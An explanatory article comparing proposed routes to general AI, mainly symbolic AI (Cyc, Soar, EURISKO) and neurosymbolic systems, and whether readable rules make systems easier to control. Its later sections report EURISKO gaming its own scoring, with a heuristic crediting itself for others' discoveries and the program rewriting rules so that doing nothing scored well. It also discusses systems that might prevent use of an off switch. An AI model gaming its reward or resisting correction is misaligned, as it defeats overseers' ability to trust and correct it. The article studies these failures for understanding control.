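# Competing routes to artificial general intelligence: symbolic AI, genetic algorithms, universal induction and whole brain emulation

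## What are the proposed routes to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess. Researchers have wanted to build AGI since the 1950s but have never agreed on where its intelligence should come from. Four proposed routes are to write down what people know as facts and rules, to evolve programs by selection, to derive a design from a mathematical theory of prediction, and to copy a human brain. The strongest systems of 2026 come from a fifth method, deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks by repeated small adjustments.

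### Why the definition is in dispute

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently proposed the term in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a 2007 book. The book defined an AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's usage, this definition did not compare the system with people.

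Later definitions differ more because they measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses scores on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. It divides the tests into ten equally weighted abilities and sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. His reason, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), is that developers can get a high score on known tasks with enough data and narrow tuning, so the score alone reveals little about generality.

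Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under rival definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under a definition based on task performance but fails under the psychological and skill-learning definitions. The evidence does not settle whether it holds under the economic definition. Newer systems would do better, but higher scores alone would not make the definitions agree.

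The comparison with people causes trouble of its own. *The Relativity of AGI*, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) in full citation, does not

 accept "human-level" as a definition at all: people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has fixed the list of tasks or the resources a machine may spend on them. Burnell's group at Google DeepMind answers with a procedure. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and compare the two on ten mental faculties. That makes the comparison measurable, though the choice of sample and tasks remains a choice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects people as a model of generality. The point is an old one. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches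 to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, observed that much human intelligence specialises in vision, movement and social life. Most people estimate abstract probabilities badly, and do much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting.

The dispute became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. More testing won't settle whether the adapter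 is part of the system under test, because that depends on how the system is defined.

Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article published the same month. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, replies that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

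Money has also depended on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract. The broad definition is enough for comparing routes, because the comparison concerns how a design could reach general intelligence, not when one did.

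### Turing's adult and child machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing had already considered several of these routes in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). The paper introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. The direct plan was to write all of those digits by hand. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers could finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, but he thought a faster method desirable.

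Turing proposed instead to program the mind of a child and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program would be short. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another.

Turing compared this search to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the search to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a random mutation.

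Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logical inference and a store of propositions, each with a status such as "established fact" or "statement by an authority". Given "everything that teacher says is true" and "teacher says: do your homework now", the second kind of machine would infer the order and carry it out. Within a few pages, Turing thus presented hand-written knowledge, selection and learning as parts that a builder might combine.

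### Four sources of intelligence

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from knowledge that people write down. Programmers state facts and rules in a formal language that humans can read, and a logic program draws conclusions from them. The system's knowledge is limited to those facts and rules and what follows from them.

Genetic algorithms use selection to find programs or designs. The computer scores each candidate in a population, discards those with low scores, and makes new ones by recombining and mutating the rest. The builder supplies the fitness function, which assigns the scores, but does not need to know how the successful candidates work.

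Universal induction starts with a mathematical ideal, which researchers then try to approximate on a real computer. Ray Solomonoff devised a method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. Marcus Hutter built on this method to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing brain. In The Conversation in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the steps as preserving a brain, cutting it into thin slices, scanning them, extracting the map of connections, adding models of how each type of neuron behaves, and running the result. He distinguished this from neuromorphic AI, which borrows design principles from the brain without copying any particular one.

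Other authors classify the approaches differently. Pennachin and Goertzel listed eight, including artificial life and "integrative" systems that combine several methods, and predicted that a different list would seem more natural within ten years. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference, sorts projects by what their builders think intelligence requires: one missing mechanism, one correct organising principle, more of something already known, or a faithful copy of nature. It puts hand-written common sense and evolution in the same class, since both camps expect intelligence to appear once there is enough of the right ingredient. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists Bostrom's five paths to intelligence far above the human level: AI, whole brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom's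 list groups symbolic, evolutionary and mathematical designs together under AI. Sorting by the source of the intelligence separates them, which matters if the source affects what builders can understand and control.

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 favored a wide range of routes to human-level machine intelligence. In the survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents could name several approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%. Neural networks got 39.6%, whole brain emulation and evolutionary methods 29% each, and logic-based systems 21.3%. Emulation was chosen by 46% of respondents from the AGI community, but by none of those from a list of the hundred most prominent AI researchers.

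### Neural networks, rewards and priors

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's main parameters. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) notes that the network's knowledge lies in these weights and not in explicit symbols, so nobody can look up a fact in it as they could in a list of rules.

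Training sets the parameters. The network starts with random values and produces an output for some example. The training program measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. Take a network with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input. For the input 2 the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1:

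- The output is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error.
- With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises by 1.6 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64.

Large networks have billions of weights or more, and training repeats the step over enormous numbers of examples. A language model's basic task is to predict the next word of a text, and the error is large when the model gave the actual word a low probability.

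When no right answer is available, a machine can still learn from rewards and punishments, which signal how well it did. Turing defined a reward as a signal that makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, and a punishment as one that makes repetition less likely. Neither definition presupposes feelings. He also saw that teaching this way alone is limited, because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Developers of language models first train them on prediction, then reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The strongest systems of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, are neural networks that owe their abilities to this kind of training, which overtook other approaches partly because it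 kept improving with more data and computation.

A prior is the probability that a learner gives to an explanation before seeing the data. Suppose one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair, and a coin picked at random lands heads seven times running. A two-headed coin always does this, and a fair coin does it with probability 1/128. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.01 for a two-headed coin and 0.99/128, or about 0.0077, for a fair one, so the chance that the coin has two heads rises from 1% to about 56%. If the prior had been one in a million, the chance after seven heads would still be only about 0.013%. Any finite set of data fits many explanations, so every learner needs some prior. In universal induction the prior is an explicit preference for simplicity, while in a neural network it is implicit in the architecture and training procedure.

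### What a route needs and what it leaves to control

Building a general intelligence takes an architecture, data and computation, and the routes trade these off differently. The architecture is the system's overall design, including its parts and how they store and process information. People have to work out a symbolic system's architecture in detail, whereas an emulation copies its architecture from the brain, whether or not anyone understands it. The data may be hand-written rules for a symbolic system, test environments for scoring a genetic algorithm's candidates, a stream of observations for universal induction, or a brain scan for emulation. More computation can make up for missing insight up to a point. Bostrom held that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, and that AIXI would need a physically impossible amount of computing power.

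Control is the ability of the builders to set a system's goals, check what its goals are, and correct or stop it. Bostrom calls the task of making superintelligent agents safe and beneficial the control problem, and he favoured the mathematical route partly because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. Builders can have one of these abilities without the others. A programmer may write a goal that anyone can read and still have written the wrong one. A trainer who hands out rewards sets the goal only indirectly, and may get a system that pursues the reward instead of the intended task. Checking a system's goals requires some view of its inner workings, but Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Correction depends on the other two abilities,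 because an off switch helps only if someone notices the fault in time and the system does not prevent its use.

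## Can general intelligence be written down as facts and rules?

The central theory of symbolic AI comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. They had spent twenty years writing programs that solved problems by manipulating symbols, and they proposed a general law to explain why such programs worked. Cyc, the largest attempt to build a general intelligence this way, began in 1984. Its builders set out to give a computer common sense one statement at a time.

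### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern, such as a particular group of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and a physical symbol system is a machine that holds expressions and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates a process, the system interprets the expression by carrying out that process. Almost any general-purpose computer fits this description.

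Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to act with the same scope of intelligence as a human being. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including the human mind, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a broad claim that researchers can use to decide what kind of cause to look for and that evidence could overturn. Their evidence was a growing collection of programs for chess, puzzles and scheduling, and computer models of how people solve problems. They added that psychology had no rival theory precise enough to program.

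That last argument has weakened the most. Neural networks are a rival that people can program, and nobody wrote their weights as expressions that represent anything. A defender can reply that networks run on computers, which are symbol systems, but then every program would confirm the hypothesis. Newell and Simon meant more by it than the familiar point that a universal machine can run any computation.

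The hypothesis also leaves open where the expressions come from. Symbolic AI, as a route to AGI, adds the assumption that people can write them.

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis, heuristic search, concerns how a symbol system uses its expressions. Stating a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. In chess the test is easy, since any player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A program therefore generates possible moves and estimates how promising each one is. It can't try everything, so its intelligence consists in trying good candidates early. It orders them using rules of thumb called heuristics.

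### A chain of rules and an exception

An inference engine is the program that applies a symbolic system's rules to its facts. Suppose someone enters these facts:

- The tumbler is glass and full of water.
- The tumbler fell onto the kitchen floor.
- The kitchen floor is hard.

And these rules:

1. If a thing is glass, it is fragile.
2. If a fragile thing falls onto a hard surface, it breaks.
3. If a thing full of water breaks, the surface under it gets wet.

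The engine matches the first rule to the tumbler and adds a new fact, that the tumbler is fragile. It can then use the second rule to derive that the tumbler breaks, and the third to derive that the kitchen floor is wet. Working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining. In backward chaining the engine starts from a question, such as whether the floor is wet, finds a rule that would give the answer, and checks whether that rule's conditions hold.

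If we add the fact that the tumbler was inside a rolled-up towel, the engine still derives a broken tumbler and a wet floor, because in classical logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. The programmer has to amend the second rule to "it breaks, unless something cushions it", and add that towels cushion things. But the tumbler might have fallen only a centimetre, or the glass might be toughened. If the water was frozen, the third rule fails instead. Each repair is easy, but the list of exceptions has no obvious end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem.

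People get by without such a list because they assume the normal case until something suggests otherwise. Logicians have built systems that do the same, drawing a conclusion by default and withdrawing it when a contrary fact turns up. This avoids having to rule out every exception in advance, but someone still has to write down which facts count against which conclusions.

### The General Problem Solver and Soar

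Even with perfect rules, an engine has to choose which one to apply next. In the late 1950s, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated the method of choosing, known as means-ends analysis, from knowledge about any particular problem. According to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needs states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding the differences between two states, and a table that links each kind of difference to operators that may reduce it.

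A traveller at home in Leeds wants to be at an office in London. The difference is a long distance, which the table connects with trains. Taking a train requires being at a station, so the program sets a subgoal of getting there. The station is two kilometres away, a difference the table connects with buses, and a bus requires a fare, which the traveller has. The program can now put the steps in order. It never evaluates irrelevant actions, such as painting the front door, because the table doesn't connect them with distance.

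GPS could use the same method in different areas, but someone had to supply the knowledge for each one, in the form of states, operators and a table. It solved logic exercises and puzzles but never a real-world problem.

Soar, which Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, could add to its own rules. Suppose the traveller can take a train or a coach and no rule favours either. Soar treats the tie as an impasse and sets up the subproblem of choosing between them. It simulates both journeys, finds that the coach arrives after the meeting starts, and returns a preference for the train. It then traces which facts the result depended on, in this case the arrival times and the start of the meeting, but not the colour of the coach. Soar builds a new rule from those facts, which says that if one option arrives before the deadline and the other after it, prefer the one that arrives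 in time. When a similar choice comes up, Soar applies the rule at once and doesn't reach an impasse.

Soar's designers called this chunking. It saves repeated work, but a chunk contains only what the older rules and facts already implied, so a system that learned by chunking alone would only get faster at using the knowledge it had.

### Cyc: common sense entered by hand

Douglas Lenat ran into a similar limit with AM, the program he wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for finding interesting new ones. One heuristic was to try a more general version of a concept that has very few examples. AM reached the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though Lenat recognised and named these results himself. After that it produced little but trivial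 arithmetic. Lenat worked out that each discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. AM had therefore made roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics, and it could not invent new heuristics. His next program, EURISKO, could revise its own heuristics, but it too eventually found little that was new.

Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck in this way because they have a vast stock of everyday knowledge to draw analogies from. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) also argued for starting with that knowledge because a program can't learn much by reading unless it already knows a good deal. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so only someone who knows about police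 and demonstrations can tell. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". His solution was to write a million statements by hand, after which the system would know enough to gather the rest from books and conversation.

The staff concentrated on facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. They wrote these facts in a formal language called CycL, in which (isa Socrates MaleHuman) means that Socrates is a man. Early versions stored each concept as a form with slots to fill in, which was awkward for a sentence like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" and worse for one about what one country believes another country wants. The team moved to a much more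 expressive logic that could handle both kinds of sentence.

Cyc handled exceptions in two ways. Most statements were true only by default, and where they conflicted the system compared the arguments for and against. The staff also put each statement in a context, or microtheory, with others that shared its assumptions. "You can usually see people's noses" belongs in a context with adequate light, and "You cannot see anything" in one of total darkness, so the two don't conflict. By 2010 the research version of Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some fifty levels deep, and a trained person could need several minutes to decide where one statement belonged.

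Reasoning over all this was slow. Lenat reports that the team kept the language expressive and the answers reasonably fast by giving up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find every conclusion that follows. The programmers then wrote special-purpose reasoners, each quick at one kind of question, which posted partial results for the others to use. Cyc had two reasoners in 1986, twenty by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

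According to Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, building its 30 million rules took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, a little under seven dollars a rule.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" to look for candidates for a study. The system was meant to return the right patients and the reasoning used to select them. Lenat later said that the clinic's work had required adding about 120,000 statements to Cyc, but that 95% of the statements it used in answering were already there. If the 95% figure is right, it is the best evidence that a broad base of common sense is useful, but it comes from the company that develops Cyc.

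Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn by itself. In 1995 Lenat expected to be close to it. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have a typical person's knowledge by 2007, and that by 2011 it would have learned everything people had written down. When he died in 2023, staff were still checking each new statement by hand.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. According to Liu, its known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems and database work, which IBM or Oracle also sold. Lenat defended Cyc partly by arguing that nobody had a better plan. He argued to the end that neural networks recognise patterns without understanding them and can't give a trustworthy account of their reasoning, whereas Cyc can show every step. He had also been more modest than his forecasts suggest. When he asked in 1995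 whether applications really needed Cyc, he answered that nobody knew, that experience would settle it, and that the most likely outcome was a mixture of tools, including neural networks.

Cycorp's secrecy makes the verdict harder to check, since the company published no results on the standard tests used for other AI systems. Part of what Liu found is therefore a lack of evidence that the project succeeded, which is weaker than evidence that it failed. But a system that had learned to read on its own would have been very hard to hide, and worth a great deal to its owners.

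### Which explanation fits the record?

The oldest criticism of symbolic AI is its brittleness: a rule-based program makes absurd mistakes just outside its speciality. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because someone had told it about reddish spots. Cyc's broad knowledge was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but without public test results, nobody outside the company can say how far it succeeded.

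The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a box changes its colour but not its position, weight or contents, and a logic program can conclude that these stay the same only if some rule implies it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer might need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action does not change. The usual remedy is a default rule that everything stays as it was unless another rule gives a reason for change. This works once someone has listed the effects of each action, but listing the effects that people know by common sense is laborious. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue is still a statue after it melts. The melted statue is still bronze, but nobody had entered the fact that a statue depends on its shape. The record suggests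 that the frame problem keeps creating extra work, but does not prove that the method is impossible.

The symbol grounding problem is more philosophical. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Cyc's symbols were similarly connected only to one another, not to anything the system could see or touch. Lenat thought that cameras and motors were a distraction. Cyc can't settle whether he was right, because there was never a version with senses to compare it with. But the first large language models learned from text alone and still handled ordinary English far better than Cyc did, so the lack of a body can't be the whole reason that Cyc never learned to read.

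The record best supports the explanation that Cyc fell short because translation from English into CycL stayed unreliable, so its staff had to keep adding knowledge by hand. In a 2006 test, a method that combined several parsers with checks by Cyc produced correct statements only about half the time. The cost mattered because the hand work never stopped, but 200 million dollars over four decades is not a large sum in AI, where developers have spent 100 million or more on training one language model. Around 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning more easily by reading than from its staff at about ten million facts. It ended up with three times as many and still depended on hand work. There seems to be no critical mass of rules, or at least not one near thirty million, beyond which a system like Cyc can acquire the rest for itself.

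The next problem is the amount of computation that inference takes. According to Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Lenat felt early on that the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. The number of possible chains of inference multiplies with each step, so if ten rules apply at every step, there are a million chains of six steps. Alonzo Church and Turing also showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it follows from given premises. For the richer logics that everyday talk about beliefs and intentions seems to need, no procedure can even list all the valid conclusions. Faster computers don't change either limit. Cycorp's special-purpose reasoners worked well enough for paying customers, but people had to write those too, which replaced some of the computation with more manual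 work.

### Neural networks propose and a checker decides

Symbolic methods have done much better since researchers stopped relying on them to generate ideas. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic part, such as a logic engine or proof checker. In the most successful arrangement, the network proposes steps and the symbolic part accepts only those that follow logically.

AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, is an early example. A language model proposes points to add to a geometric drawing, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, a person would mark the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles are equal. A logic engine working only with the original points may get stuck. The deductions after adding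 the midpoint are mechanical, but choosing it is not, because there are infinitely many points one could add. Chen and Jiang (2026) report in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry on over 100 million synthetic problems and that it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, extended the method beyond geometry by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program in Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The network can therefore be wrong most of the time, since a bad proof only wastes some computation. The results of these checks also served as rewards in training, so AlphaProof could improve without a mathematician grading its proofs.

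By late 2026 this had grown from competition problems to major research. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was formalized in Lean a day after the models found it, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff did the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with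 Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

These projects turn prose into formal logic on a large scale, which is the step where Cyc stalled. But mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because its terms have exact definitions and new information doesn't create exceptions to a theorem. A faulty translation of a proof usually fails the check, whereas no program can check a statement about everyday life in the same way. The success also gives little support to the idea that intelligence can be written down, because the checker uses a few fixed rules and the ability to find proofs comes from training.

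Outside mathematics, researchers are still working out how to connect the neural and symbolic halves. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, listed open problems after a French workshop that October. One is the amount of computation required. Many neurosymbolic systems have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that satisfy a formula, and doing this exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether any combination satisfies it. Engineers can compile the rules into a circuit to answer repeated questions quickly, but the circuit may be too large to build. The group rejects the conclusion that such methods cannot scale. Approximate training has already worked on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids, with some loss of accuracy or guarantees.

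Their other main worry is that a network may satisfy every rule while attaching the wrong meaning to the symbols, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the action is the same, the network can learn to treat pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. If an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians. In a simpler case, a network sees three pictures of handwritten digits and is told only that the first two must add up to the third. It can obey this rule by reading every picture as zero.

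Adding rules narrows the possible readings but doesn't always leave just one. Engineers can instead train the network on examples labelled with the intended concepts, which ties each symbol to its meaning more directly. But people then have to choose the concepts and label the examples, which brings back some of the manual work that neural networks were supposed to avoid.

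## Is a system built from readable rules easier to control?

Supporters of symbolic AI have long argued that a system is easier to control if people can read its rules. Programmers, they say, can write its goals in directly instead of encouraging them through rewards, and anyone can trace a conclusion back to the rules and facts behind it. Because the rules have exact meanings, a mathematician can also prove that the system will never do certain things. This works for a small program whose symbols are labelled accurately. It gets harder as the number of rules grows, as neural networks start supplying the symbols, and as the system acts on a world that nobody has fully described.

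### Tracing a conclusion

Traceability was a selling point of Cyc. A doctor at the Cleveland Clinic who disagreed with Cyc's choice of a patient was supposed to be able to find the faulty rule, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

But a trace explains a conclusion only after the system has reached it. Predicting the next conclusion requires knowing how the rules interact. Liu repeats a story about a language program whose author had translated "X fell" as "Gravity carried X downward". Another rule held that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. Gravity has no arms, legs or friends, so the program concluded that gravity had drowned. Anyone reading the trace would see the mistake at once, but probably would not have foreseen it from reading the two rules separately. Cyc's 30 million rules form about 450 trillion pairs,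 and many conclusions need more than two rules. Its builders therefore had to rely on testing, as the builders of neural networks do.

The trace of a neurosymbolic system is also incomplete. Marra and colleagues point out that it faithfully describes the symbolic reasoning but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. This is why reasoning shortcuts, such as the driving system's confusion of pedestrians with red lights, are a problem for control. That system can encounter a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. If the network outputs "red light" in the first three cases and never outputs "pedestrian", the system still makes the right decision in all four. More training on the same decisions cannot correct the network, because the decisions are already right. An inspector reading the log would find "red light, therefore stop", which is a valid inference and a correct action,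 and could detect the fault only by comparing the log with the camera images.

Marra and colleagues suggest letting users correct the symbols as the system runs. Engineers can also take the concepts from a network already trained on pictures and text, but they may import the network's mistakes in those concepts.

### A readable goal can still be wrong

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, illustrate their method with a car that can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. They write this rule as (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". The system gives zero probability to any combination that breaks the rule and divides the probability among the rest.

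The formula (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward fails in only one of the eight combinations, when the light is green, the road is clear and the car stays put. Driving through a red light satisfies it, and so does driving into a blocked road. The English sentence permits the car to move in good conditions, whereas the formula requires it to move then and doesn't restrict it in bad ones. A safety rule would reverse the implication to forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear). This is a small example, but it shows how easily a reader can misread a formula, even one with three variables.

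The group's experiments tested whether language models could translate English descriptions into formulas. The models often produced formulas similar to those of human experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was. Errors matter because a formula that is too strict rules out some correct answers, while one that is too loose allows wrong ones.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, Lenat's successor to AM, had readable rules and could rewrite them. It stored each heuristic as a record with named slots for its conditions and actions, its creator, and its Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000 that affected how often the program used it (Lenat, 1983). It stored other concepts in the same kind of record, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics as easily as on numbers or spaceships.

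One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to H12, a much-used heuristic that joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy passed a preliminary test of relevance far more often, but was actually relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a condition. It tried these only some of the time, recorded how they performed, and kept two. Lenat had also hoped EURISKO could usefully rewrite its main control code, but this always led to bugs.

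EURISKO's greatest success was a tournament win in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Over 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO varied the design, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. About once every twelve hours, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted rules he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%.

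At the national tournament in July 1981, most players brought about twenty big ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with thick armour and many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed five. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. EURISKO won the tournament and won again in 1982 under new rules. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the event if he entered and won a third time (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*).

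Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game and no general principles of naval design. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. All of these rules were in print, and the game's designers had even analysed them by computer and concluded that about twenty giant ships made the best fleet.

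EURISKO's scoring system had a loophole too. A heuristic called H59, one of the first the program created, rose almost to the maximum Worth, and Lenat could not see why at first. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture scored highly, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics gained Worth from the discoveries credited to them, so H59 kept rising without discovering anything. Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. In the end, he set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

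In a later account that Liu quotes, Lenat described finding the program "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could meet that goal by doing nothing all night. He had to add another rule that the program could not change. Another fault, a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, needed no fix because that heuristic was among the first eliminated.

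Being able to read the rules helped Lenat find the lines responsible and explain exactly what they did, which is much harder when a fault is spread across the weights of a neural network. But he looked at H59 only because its score was so high, and he might never have noticed a fault that didn't affect the scores. He fixed the problem by putting some code out of the program's reach, which engineers can also do with a system that nobody can read.

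The evidence comes mostly from Lenat himself. A Traveller magazine printed the 1981 fleet, but he never published the source code, which was found in Stanford's backups only after his death. One program is enough to show that readable code doesn't prevent such faults, but not how common they are.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof can cover cases that nobody has inspected. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should build AGI so that it provably meets requirements they have set. Both then joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who brought several such proposals together. Their plan adds three things to the AI:

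- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
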